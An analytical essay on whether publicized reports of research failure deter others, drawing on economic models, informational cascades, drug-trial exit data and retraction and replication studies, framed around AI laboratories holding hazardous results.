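# Do publicized dead ends deter others from a line of research?

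## What a publicized dead end is, and the claim that it deters

A publicized dead end is a public report or verdict that a line of research has failed, cannot work or is not worth pursuing. Such reports are an ordinary part of science, and they save effort when they lead other people to try something else. In AI safety, a practical question is whether others would leave a dangerous line of AI research alone if they were told it had failed. This matters to anyone who holds a dangerous AI result, meaning a finding about AI, or made by AI, whose spread would make serious harm easier. A laboratory with such a result might say nothing, or it might announce that the work had failed. Either way, it would be relying on other groups not to investigate for themselves.

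### Four forms of negative verdict

Negative verdicts on a line of research take four main forms:

- A null result or failed replication. A company runs a large drug trial, and the patients who took the drug do no better than those who took the placebo.
- An argument that something is impossible or limited. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that the simplest neural networks cannot compute some elementary functions.
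- Withdrawal by a funder or a state. US agencies cut their support for machine translation after an advisory committee judged it poor value in 1966.
- Discredit. Most physicists came to treat cold fusion, a nuclear reaction that two chemists claimed in 1989 to have produced at room temperature, as an embarrassment.

How much a null result establishes depends on the experiment. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, distinguishes sound experiments that find no effect, flawed experiments (with too small a sample or the wrong statistical test, for example), and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Only a sound experiment counts against the idea itself, and researchers at another laboratory may well suspect that the first team made a mistake, especially if they hope the idea works. An impossibility proof is more conclusive, but it holds only under its assumptions,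 so a researcher who can drop one of them can continue.

Withdrawals of funding are harder to interpret. A funder may stop paying because the work failed, the budget shrank, or a new director prefers other work. Outsiders usually see the decision but have to guess the reason.

Discredit works partly through stigma, which is damage to reputation from being associated with a line of work, regardless of the evidence. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes how this happens with topics that attract crackpots. Serious academics avoid these topics for fear of looking flaky, and important areas may then go unexplored because the most able people are protecting their reputations. Bostrom considers this a danger to society, but it would be the desired effect for someone who wants a line of research abandoned.

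### How a ban or a warning differs

Someone who issues a ban or a safety warning tells others not to do the work, which is different from saying that the approach does not work. A ban or warning often implies that the approach can work, since few people forbid what they think is impossible.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models how a rival might respond to a warning. Laboratory A has verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Laboratory B reads any warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. Confirmation of the danger raises the harm B can expect from rushing, since B would also suffer in an accident. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so B also infers that A is probably ahead, which makes catching up more valuable while the market is still open. In an example with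 illustrative payoffs, B expects to lose 1.4 units by speeding up when it has heard nothing. If A had to publish any evidence it had, B would expect to gain 1 unit by speeding up after a warning.

Laboratories with a real lead have the most to lose from pursuit, so they keep quiet more often, and B discounts a voluntary warning accordingly. That weakens the effect without removing it: in one version of the example B still speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings. (The sign can also flip. If A's lead were beyond reach, news of it would discourage B.)

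If B believed a report of failure, B would see nothing to catch up with. Someone who only wants to keep others away may therefore find a false dead end, a report of failure they know to be untrue, more attractive than a warning. But it isn't always clear whether a decision signals a dead end. When a state gives up a weapon, its rivals may take this as a sign that the weapon isn't useful, as a moral or diplomatic gesture, or as a trick.

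### What others may do in response

Exit means that researchers stop pursuing a line of work after hearing that it has failed. Delay means that a discovery comes later than it would have without the negative report. Exit does not always cause delay, because even if ninety groups out of a hundred leave a field, the group that was going to make the discovery may be among the ten that stay.

Work can also move to another country, institution or sector (displacement), or continue unpublished or under another name (hidden continuation). Both can look like exit to anyone who measures a field by counting papers or one country's grants. Finally, someone may take up a line of research because others have left it (contrarian entry). A deserted field is attractive because there is less competition and whoever turns out to be right gets most of the credit.

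### The deterrence argument

Economists and lawyers have argued for publicizing failure mostly as a way to reduce waste. *Rewarding Failure*, a paper on the incentives to disclose unsuccessful research, argues that firms should reveal what did not work so that other firms can avoid the same fruitless lines of research.

Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model this idea. Two firms start on a risky line of research that may yield a large prize or may be a dead end that yields nothing. A safe line offers a smaller but certain prize. A firm that discovers the dead end moves to the safe line and keeps quiet, because a rival still working on the risky line is not competing for the safe prize. The rival keeps wasting money, which it would not do if both firms' findings were public. Akcigit and Liu illustrate the benefit of sharing findings with the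 Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians worked on an open problem together on a blog and solved a more general version of it in 37 days. They credit the speed to nobody having to repeat anyone else's failed attempt.

So there is a respectable argument that reports of failure redirect research. The deterrence argument applies the same mechanism to a line of research that someone wants left alone. It has four premises:

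1. Capable groups hear the report and believe it.
2. All of them stop.
3. They stay away long enough to matter.
4. Others whom the report attracts do not replace them.

The second premise is much more demanding than anything the economists need. For them, a report that deters nine firms out of ten has removed most of the waste. But if the aim is to stop a dangerous discovery, the tenth firm may be enough to defeat that aim. Suppose ten groups could make the discovery and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of giving up. The chance that all ten give up is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Real groups watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a shared loss of confidence could raise that figure.

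Who leaves first also matters. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm that has found nothing and has seen no success from its rival may abandon a risky line that is not a dead end. When this happens, the less productive firm always switches first. The firms in this result are discouraged by the absence of success, not by a report of failure, and the model assumes that every success is public. An AI laboratory can keep a success to itself, so its silence is weaker evidence of failure. But if the pattern carries over even roughly, the group most likely to make the discovery is also the last to leave.

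The third premise distinguishes honest reports from dishonest ones. Someone who ignores a report of a dead end and carries on will find nothing if the report is true, which makes it more credible, but may succeed if it is false. Publishing that success would end the deterrence for everyone else and show that the sender was either mistaken or lying.

### What concealment adds

The reason to conceal a true result is that it may be an information hazard. Bostrom coined the term for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His paper explicitly leaves aside the harms of false information, so his typology covers the hazardous finding but not a false report of a dead end, which is one possible way to keep that finding from spreading.

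Some information hazards consist of detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but others need no detail. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will try to copy it and succeed. News that something can be done, without the method, is an existence signal. It raises other people's estimate of what the work will yield, which is the opposite of a publicized dead end's effect.

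A recent case comes close to a pure existence signal. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A British official called the discovery "new" and "valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore learn that an AI model can find such weaknesses. They also learn roughly where to look, because according to the statement, the newer post-quantum standards rest on different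 mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

The companies revealed that much because they wanted everyone to move to the newer standards quickly, and it is hard to hurry people without telling them that something is wrong. The case also shows how little one laboratory may control. If either company had announced that its cryptographic research had led nowhere, the other would still have had the result.

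It is harder to say how strongly an existence signal acts. In OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that two Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, had been solved. It then set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The company says that by 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it had a resolution of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The rumour seems to have set off a discovery within days, but OpenAI also credited a jump in its model's performance, which might have prompted the same attempt a little later. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic, asked whether the model had had access to drafts that the pair had entered into OpenAI's own coding tool. If it had,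 OpenAI would have received far more than an existence signal. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

Concealment, whether by silence, partial disclosure or a false report, therefore needs a fifth premise, the upkeep premise: the burden of keeping up the silence or the false report is acceptable to the sender. Akcigit and Liu give the example of Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and released one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. Wiles worked alone, whereas a company has employees who change jobs, computing bills, and perhaps customers who need a warning. Failed concealment can also leave the sender worse off than openness about the topic would have, because, as Bostrom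 points out, an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

### Two problems of inference

History offers plenty of publicized dead ends against which to test these premises, but two difficulties affect every case.

One difficulty in testing the claim is that we can see what researchers did after a negative report but not what they would have done without it. If a field empties out after a damning review, the review may have been the cause, or the experiments may have been going badly and the reviewer wrote down what everyone in the field already knew and was acting on. Ding meets the same obstacle with a recent warning. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme. But that programme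 had been running since February, and Ding concludes that one cannot tell from public records whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Learning more would require the rival's plans from before the announcement, which companies and weapons programmes rarely publish. Without such plans, the best substitute is a comparison with similar lines of research that received no negative report, and its value depends on how similar they were.

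The other difficulty is selective memory. People retell the stories of rejected ideas that succeeded decades later because they are good stories, but seldom write about ideas that stayed rejected. Suppose scientists declared 200 lines of research dead and 10 later revived. If historians write about all 10 revivals but only 10 of the other 190, their readers will think that half of all dead ends revive, when the true share is 5 per cent.

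The scientific record contains few failures. Lee cites a finding by Annie Franco and colleagues that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Lee also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96 per cent of standard papers reported positive results, against 44 per cent of Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of hypothesis that people choose to test in each format. Publicized dead ends are therefore an unrepresentative sample of all dead ends. To measure what publicity adds, we would naturally compare them with the lines of research that people dropped without telling anyone, but most of those are missing from the record.

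Lost cases could count for or against deterrence if they came to light. Suppose that a government once convinced its rivals that a workable weapon was hopeless, and nobody ever checked. Historians would record the weapon as an ordinary failure and miss a case of successful deterrence. A secret programme that continued after a public verdict and never came to light would have the opposite effect, because it would look like exit. Clinical trials are a partial exception. Public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov can list a trial before anyone knows its outcome, so a failure can stay in the count even if no journal reports it.

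## How a reported failure should change a researcher's choice

A researcher who hears that someone else's attempt failed has to estimate how likely the idea still is to succeed and decide whether that chance justifies the time and money another attempt would take. Two researchers who agree on the odds can still make opposite choices, because one has cheaper equipment or no better project to work on.

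### What one failure does to the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence. For a failed test it reads:

P(sound | failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) / P(failure)

Suppose researchers give an idea a 20 per cent chance of being sound. Suppose also that a dead end always fails its first test, while a sound idea fails half the time because early experiments often go wrong for reasons unrelated to the idea. Out of 100 such ideas, all 80 dead ends and 10 of the 20 sound ideas would fail. Of the 90 ideas that failed, 10 would be sound, so a failure lowers the chance that an idea is sound from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

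The reported failure cuts the chance that the idea is sound by nearly half, but not close to zero, because even sound ideas often failed. If the test were better and sound ideas failed it only one time in twenty, the same result would leave a chance of about 1 per cent.

The decision rule is to continue if

pV − c > the value of the best alternative

where p is the chance of success, V the payoff from success and c the cost of trying. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, starts from an equivalent rule to study how drug companies respond to their rivals' failures. Let the payoff be 100 and the best alternative be worth 0, and assume that the next test is thorough enough to succeed whenever the idea is sound. The expected gain from continuing is then:

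| Independent failures so far | Chance the idea is sound | Team whose test costs 15 | Team whose test costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +5 | +15 |
| 1 | 11% | −3.9 | +6.1 |
| 2 | 6% | −9.1 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 3% | −12 | −2 |

The team with the expensive test should stop after one reported failure, while the team with the cheap test should carry on until it has heard of three. Those three must be independent, because later failures add very little evidence if every team bought the same faulty component.

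Most of what could change this result is unrelated to the quality of the report. If both teams had another project worth 7, even the team with the cheap test would leave after one failure, so a reported failure is most likely to deter researchers who have a good alternative. An enthusiast who began at 50 per cent would still be at 33 per cent after the failure and would continue at either cost. Costs also fall, and if the expensive test dropped from 15 to 5 over a few years, the team that left would have reason to return even though nobody had learned anything new about the idea. That is a problem for the third premise of the deterrence argument, that groups stay away long enough to matter.

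When a rival fails and drops out, p falls, but the payoff V may rise because the remaining company would have the market to itself. In the example, the expensive team would continue after one failure if its rival's departure raised the payoff from 100 to more than 135. Krieger includes both effects in the model. In the drug trials, the bad news about the technology usually mattered more than the loss of a competitor.

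All of this assumes that the report is honest. Suppose readers suspect that laboratories report half of their successful tests as failures. Of the 20 sound ideas, readers would then expect 10 to produce honest reports of failure and 5 to produce false ones. So 15 of the 95 ideas reported as failures would be sound, or nearly 16 per cent, which is enough for the expensive team to continue. False reports of failure therefore deter other researchers only while those researchers think such reports are fairly rare.

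### Why exit by most groups is not exit by all

The more groups there are, the less likely it is that all of them give up. Suppose 50 groups could pursue the idea, and after the report each has a 5 per cent chance of continuing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 stop is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so the chance that at least one continues is about 92 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each group's chance of continuing would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

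The chance that at least one group continues depends heavily on whether the groups decide independently. If all 50 always made the same choice, it would be just 5 per cent. Reality is presumably somewhere between full independence and this. Suppose the report is equally likely to be convincing, in which case each group has a 1 per cent chance of continuing, or unconvincing, in which case each has a 9 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one group continues drops to about 69 per cent.

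The calculation also treats the groups as interchangeable. If they differ, whether work continues depends on the group with the cheapest test, the highest hopes or the worst alternatives, rather than on the average group's opinion of the idea. That group may continue despite a report that would stop nearly all the others.

### How exit turns into delay

Even if some groups continue, the discovery may come later. Suppose the idea is sound and each of the 50 groups has a 2 per cent chance of making the discovery in a given year. Their combined rate is 50 × 0.02 = 1 discovery a year, so the average wait is about one year. If 90 per cent of the groups leave, the remaining five have a combined rate of 0.1 a year, and the average wait is about ten years.

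Nine extra years could be very valuable to someone who needs time to prepare a defence. But ten years is only an average. If the rate of success is constant, there is about a 10 per cent chance that one of the five succeeds within the first year, and an even chance that one does within seven years.

The nine-year delay in this example depends largely on the assumption that all the groups are equally skilled. Suppose instead that the five groups that stay were always the best, with a rate of 10 per cent a year each, while the other 45 contributed about 1.1 per cent each. The average wait is still one year before the exit and becomes two years after it, so the departure of 45 groups adds only one year. If the best groups left instead, the delay would be much longer than nine years.

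The remaining groups may also slow down, because they could lose funding, students and colleagues who would have caught their mistakes. If each group's rate halved to 1 per cent, the average wait would double to 20 years. Alternatively, the groups that left may come back. If all 45 returned after five years, the average wait would be about four and a half years, since the discovery would either have happened already or usually follow soon after their return.

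### When researchers watch one another

Researchers notice who has dropped a topic and draw conclusions from it. This can lead everyone to the same wrong choice even when each person reasons correctly, as Banerjee (1992) showed in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade starts when other people's earlier decisions outweigh a person's private evidence, so that the person would make the same choice whatever that evidence was.

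Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that a journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who learns of the rejection, and who can't judge the paper perfectly, should lean towards rejecting it. If the second journal rejects it too, a referee at a third has even more reason to do so, although the second rejection was partly based on the first.

Their model applies directly to research. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being sound and is worth pursuing only if that chance is above half. Each laboratory runs a private pilot study that is right 75 per cent of the time. The laboratory can see whether earlier ones pursued the idea, but not their data.

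1. The first laboratory gets a bad result and drops the idea.
2. The second would also drop it after a bad result. After a good one, the two results cancel out and the laboratory tosses a coin. Suppose it drops the idea.
3. The third gets a good result. Its researchers can infer that the first pilot was bad and that the second probably was. Bayes' rule gives them a 42 per cent chance that the idea is sound, so they drop it.
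4. The third laboratory would have dropped the idea after a bad result as well, so its decision reveals nothing about its pilot. The fourth laboratory faces exactly the same choice as the third, and so does every laboratory after it.

A hundred laboratories may then have abandoned the idea because of at most two pilots. If each pilot is correct with probability q, the chance that a long sequence of laboratories settles on pursuing a sound idea is q(q + 1) / [2(1 − q + q²)]. For q = 0.75, this is 81 per cent, and in the other 19 per cent of cases the laboratories all end up dropping the idea.

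This is probably the best theoretical support for the second premise, that all capable groups stop. Banerjee models people searching for one correct option among many. Someone in a large enough population must find it if everyone follows only their own information. When people watch one another, there is a chance that nobody finds it, and adding more people never reduces that chance to zero.

But a cascade is easy to break because it rests on a couple of early results. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal can be enough to break one, even if it is less informative than a single pilot. In their simulations with 75 per cent accuracy, the chance of ending in the right cascade rose from 81 to 86 per cent when, on average, one public signal arrived per 1,000 decisions, and to 98 per cent with ten. So the mechanism that could make everyone leave also makes it easy for them to return,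 which is a problem for any argument that relies on both the second and third premises.

Some people act on their own evidence instead of following others, which makes a publicized failure less likely to deter everyone. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which overconfident entrepreneurs trust their own evidence too much and, by acting on it, give everyone who comes after them something to learn from. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reports that groups in laboratory experiments do fall into cascades, but individual subjects sometimes act on their private information when the theory predicts that they should follow the others. Subjects also pay for private information more often than a perfect Bayesian would.

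A reported failure can mislead a field for longer if it is published without its data. In the basic cascade model, if each newcomer could read all the earlier pilot data, evidence would accumulate and the laboratories would eventually settle on the right answer.

### When the evidence stops coming

Data on an idea come mainly from the people still working on it, so sharing data doesn't completely solve the problem. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this in computer models in 2007 and 2010. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) explain and test those models in their paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*

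In the 2007 version, each researcher chooses between an established method, which works 50 per cent of the time, and a new one, which could be slightly better or slightly worse. The new method is in fact better, at 50.1 per cent. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of whichever method they think is better, then updates on those results and on the results of the researchers they are in contact with. Researchers learn nothing about the new method by using the old one, so if a run of bad luck convinces everyone that the new method is worse, nobody will produce the evidence that could correct the mistake.

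When everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky run of results with a new method reaches the whole community at once. When researchers form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, so some people keep using the method, and their later results can win the others back. Zollman found that sparser networks took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method, a result Rosenstock and colleagues call the Zollman effect. It gives some theoretical support to the idea that a well-publicized early failure can end a good line of research.

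Rosenstock and colleagues then reran the model with a much wider range of settings, and the ring's advantage mostly disappeared. With ten researchers, it was under 2 percentage points when the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero at 52.5 per cent. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1 per cent, the fully connected network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring found it in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication helps only when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, and the methods are nearly equal. Even then, they recommend instead having researchers who keep testing an unpromising option, or setting stricter standards for how much evidence should settle a question.

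In the 2025 survey, Zollman likewise limits the benefit of varied approaches to difficult problems, and accepts that preserving variety slows down agreement.

It is hard to say which side of this line a dangerous discovery would fall on. A few good tests should reveal a method that clearly works, though they couldn't separate success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. But early versions of the method may look no better than what already exists, and if only a handful of groups can afford the tests, conditions are closer to the ones Zollman chose. Rosenstock and colleagues say they don't know which real communities these models fit. In the models, a mistaken exit is easily reversed, because a single stubborn group that keeps testing can supply the missing evidence.

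### Failures that nobody reports

So far someone has always announced the failure, or at least visibly given up. When firms hide their dead ends, as they do in the model by Akcigit and Liu, each has to interpret its rival's silence. The longer a rival goes without announcing a success, the more likely it is that the rival has found a dead end and moved on in secret. If neither firm has found anything and both are still following their original plans, a firm's belief after time t that the risky line is good is

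μ(t) = μ₀ / [1 + (1 − μ₀)λt]

where μ₀ is the initial belief and λ is the rate at which the rival gets results. Akcigit and Liu work through an example with figures from the drug industry. Both firms start with a belief of one in six, and the stronger firm gets results two and a half times as fast as the weaker. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's belief has fallen to about 6 per cent and it switches to the safe line. The stronger firm has been watching a slower rival, whose silence means less, and still believes there is a 9 per cent chance. In this equilibrium it never leaves the risky line merely because it has heard nothing. It continues until it gets a result of its own or its rival's announcements settle the question.

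When the two firms in the example keep their findings secret instead of sharing them, they spend a combined average of 14.9 years on risky research for every successful drug, up from 11, and the average cost per drug rises from $382 million to $499 million. The firms have an incentive to hide their findings only if the safe line is worth something after costs, but even $1 is enough, and the resulting waste is 12 per cent of the total value that they could have achieved by cooperating.

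In this model a dead end has no chance of success, so if one were published, no firm would continue, however cheap its research. Deterrence this strong requires proof. Akcigit and Liu propose a scheme in which a firm's rival pays it for reporting a dead end. They assume that the firm can support its claim with results and data, which it would have to fabricate if the claim were false.

If firms always published their dead ends, a rival's silence would no longer be a bad sign, and the weaker firm would have no reason to abandon a good line after 36 months. In Krieger's model, companies expect to hear about failures, so they even become more confident that the technology works when no such news arrives. Expecting to hear about failures also makes companies more willing to start a risky project, since they can save their remaining costs if a rival fails first.

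When researchers in a field publish successes and hide failures, silence about a project suggests that it failed, which discourages others from trying the same thing. Where researchers normally report failures, competitors who know about a project could reasonably take silence as a sign that the work is going well, and be encouraged. A laboratory that wanted to conceal a dangerous result by saying nothing would therefore have to know which kind of field it was in.

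## Measured responses to failed trials, retractions and failed replications

We can't work out from theory how many people stop working on something when they hear that it has failed, but several research teams have tried to measure this for failed drug trials, retracted papers and failed replications. Teams studying drug trials count the projects that companies shut down, which is close to what the deterrence argument is about. Those studying retractions and replications mostly count citations, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

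### Separating the news from everything else

Economists often use difference-in-differences to estimate what companies would have done without the news of a rival's failure. They compare the change in a group that received the news with the change over the same period in a similar group that did not.

Suppose companies normally drop 2 per cent of their projects each quarter, and this rises to 5 per cent among projects whose rivals have just failed and to 3 per cent among similar projects with no such news. The increases are three percentage points and one, so the estimated effect of the news is two points.

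The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the news. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups were changing by different amounts before the news.

### How many drug projects stop

Krieger applied this method to 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease, and phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Companies have to disclose much about their trials, and commercial services alert subscribers when a competitor abandons a project, so hardly any company would have missed a close rival's failure.

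Krieger compared each project with others in the same disease area that had been in phase II for equally long. The effect of a rival's failure depended heavily on how similar the two projects were:

| Rival project that failed | Change in exit rate within two quarters |
|---|---|
| Any rival | No detectable change |
| Same disease, different technology | No detectable change |
| Same technology, any disease | +23% |
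| Same technology, different disease | +17% |
| Same technology, same disease | +109% |

The 23 per cent is Krieger's figure, although the published coefficient of 0.274 works out at about 32 per cent. "Same technology" means that both drugs act on the same biological target in the same way. The average for all rivals is close to zero because most failures involve a different technology. About 95 per cent of projects were exposed to at least one such failure in their own disease area, while only about one in ten were ever exposed to a failure that matched in both technology and disease area.

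A report of failure mainly affects people doing nearly the same thing, and to reach them, whoever reports it must describe fairly exactly what was tried. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's failure as part of the reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

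More than doubling the exit rate is a large response, but companies officially ended only 1.2 per cent of the projects in an average quarter. At double that rate, about five out of 100 projects would stop within six months of a close rival's failure, instead of two or three. Companies sometimes keep listing projects they have abandoned, so Krieger also counted projects with no further reported activity as exits. The average exit rate was then 4 per cent a quarter, and rivals' failures had similar effects, which would mean about 16 exits in 100 instead of 8. The extra exits after the closest failures all seem to come in those first six months.

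This finding is poor support for the premise that all capable groups stop. The great majority of companies carried on after a close rival's failure, although they had good reason to take it seriously, since estimates of the average cost of a phase II trial run from $13 million to $80 million. But most had already paid for part of their trial, so they had less to save by stopping than a newcomer would by not starting. Krieger's data don't show how many companies decided never to start.

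Two drugs that work the same way might also fail independently at about the same time. Krieger tested for this by restricting the sample to projects early in phase II, which would rarely have had final results of their own because the median trial lasts more than two years. The estimates barely changed. Exits also did not rise in the three quarters before the rival's announcement, as they might have if both companies had been getting bad results.

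In Akcigit and Liu's model, the more productive firm stays in a line of research longer. Krieger found that developers whose projects had entered phase II before the failed rival responded at least as strongly as those whose projects had entered after it. But the 3,195 projects in phase III, the last stage of trials, showed no detectable response to phase II failures. Krieger attributes this to their developers already having enough data of their own. Phase III teams may also see a phase II failure as news from a less advanced project, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to a phase III failure.

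Companies were also slower to leave when more evidence was on the way. After a failure in the same technology but a different disease, the exit rate rose by about 88 per cent among projects with few remaining rivals in that technology, and by only 16 per cent among projects with many. A company with many rivals can expect another informative result soon, so it has less reason to act on any single failure. This would make a publicized dead end least effective where the most groups are working. (After failures that matched on both disease and technology, the number of remaining rivals made no clear difference.)

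Krieger estimates that without news of rivals' failures, companies would have ended 129 fewer projects, about 5 per cent of the total, and kept trials running for another 1,683 project-quarters. This implies that companies redirected more than $2 billion because of the news. The calculation is rough because companies would also have started different projects if they had expected no such news.

### When a retraction spreads to its neighbours

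A retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published paper by its authors or the journal. It usually means that the evidence for a claim is unreliable, but the claim may still be true, and other researchers could respond by testing it properly. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied what happened to research on the same topics after 1,104 retractions in the life sciences.

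They used the keywords in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to find about 60,000 related articles that were published before the retraction and shared no authors with the retracted paper. For comparison, they took about 110,000 articles printed immediately before or after the related ones in the same journal issues.

Relative to such controls, citations to the retracted papers themselves fell by 69 per cent, so most of the people who might have used them evidently found out. Citations to the related, unretracted articles fell by about 6 per cent, and that gap kept widening over the ten years of the study. In 202 cases the reason for the retraction left the findings intact (the publisher had printed an article twice, for example). Related work lost no citations in those cases, so readers seem to have paid attention to why a paper was withdrawn.

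Citations might fall without any change in the amount of research, so Azoulay and colleagues also counted new papers and grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They did this for retractions that left the findings clearly invalid. Their estimates imply about 27 per cent fewer new papers and 74 per cent less NIH funding in the affected fields than in comparison fields.

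These effects are much larger than the drop in citations, but they are harder to interpret. Each "field" has only about four papers a year, so a scientist who moved to a neighbouring topic would count as having left. Azoulay and colleagues say they cannot pinpoint where people went. The funding figure includes only grants that led to a paper in the same field within three years, so it falls automatically when there are fewer papers. Some of the missing papers may also be ones that the discredited authors would have written themselves, because first authors on retracted papers, who are often junior researchers, were less likely than senior authors to publish in the field again.

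Even if the entire 27 per cent shortfall came from researchers leaving the line of research, nearly three-quarters of the expected papers still appeared. Some of those who stayed seem to have built on earlier work instead. Articles that the retracted paper had cited gained about 6 per cent in citations after the retraction, while articles that had cited the retracted paper lost about 15 per cent.

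The response was stronger in "hot" fields, where an unusually large share of the papers were recent. Related articles there lost about 14 per cent of their citations, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. Drug companies with many rivals in the same technology were less inclined to leave after one distant failure. Activity in a field therefore seems to have strengthened the response among academics and weakened it among companies, although the comparison is loose because citing a paper is very different from running a trial.

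### Learning or stigma

Researchers might avoid a field after a retraction because they have learned that it is less promising than they thought, or because they are afraid of being associated with it. Azoulay and colleagues give an example of the first. Jan Hendrik Schön, at Bell Labs, fraudulently reported spectacular results with transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that the effect was impossible with the materials he had used, so researchers who gave up on it had learned something true about its prospects.

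In a 2005 paper, Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues in South Korea claimed to have produced stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the fraud came to light, other scientists avoided everything in the paper. In 2007, a team at Harvard showed that some of the paper's lesser claims offered useful insights into other ways of producing stem cells.

This distinction affects who can be deterred. Evidence that a project will fail should matter to anyone who wants it to succeed, whereas stigma mostly affects people whose careers depend on their peers' opinions.

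Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing retractions for fraud with retractions for honest error, using only the 589 in which the findings were invalid. If researchers were responding only to the news that a result was wrong, it shouldn't matter whether the cause was a forged image or a contaminated sample. But related articles lost about 8 per cent of their citations after retractions for fraud and had no measurable loss after retractions for honest error.

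They also compared academics with scientists in industry, on the assumption that a company will pursue an unfashionable topic if it might lead to a product. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers by about 73 per cent, so the company scientists knew about the retractions and believed them. Academics also cut their citations to related work by about 5 per cent, while company scientists cut theirs by less than 1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

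Company research tends to be more applied, and applied researchers may cite papers for different reasons. To check this, Azoulay and colleagues looked separately at related articles that no patent had ever cited, which are more likely to be basic research. Academics cut their citations to those articles by about 7 per cent, and company scientists again hardly changed theirs.

The difference between fraud and error could have other explanations. Fraud might be a sign that honest work in the area doesn't produce results, or that other papers there are fraudulent too. Azoulay accepted in MIT News' *Should scientists handle retractions differently?* that fields hit by fraud and by error may differ in their potential for further research. The contrast with industry is harder to explain this way, because undetected fraud would waste a company's money too. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stigma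 probably accounts for part of the decline, but they can't measure how much.

If they are right, stigma drives out some academics but has little effect on companies. This seriously limits what discrediting a line of research can achieve when the research has commercial value. However, an ordinary retraction carries far less stigma than cold fusion did, so these figures don't show how strong the effect can become.

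### Who hears about a failed replication, and who believes it

A failed replication seems to have much less effect than a retraction, even though it is a more direct report of a dead end, since another team has tried the same thing and found nothing.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined citations to 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading journals in psychology and economics, and from *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate had been cited about 16 more times a year than those that succeeded, and this gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read later papers that cited the failed findings, and only 12 per cent of these acknowledged the failure.

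Other studies of psychology found much the same. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little evidence that 95 replication attempts had changed how often people cited the originals. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* covers 98 articles and reports that a failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent relative to a successful one, a difference that could easily have been chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication. All three studies rely at least partly on the same project, which repeated about 100 psychology experiments and published the results in 2015, so they are not independent.

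In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2021) began with 204 replicated economics studies, just over half of which had failed to replicate. They matched up to 142 of them with unreplicated studies that had gained citations at nearly the same rate before the replication. Over at least three years after the replication, they found no citation penalty for a negative result. Their method works best for papers with few citations, because famous papers have few close matches, so the finding is weaker evidence about prominent failures.

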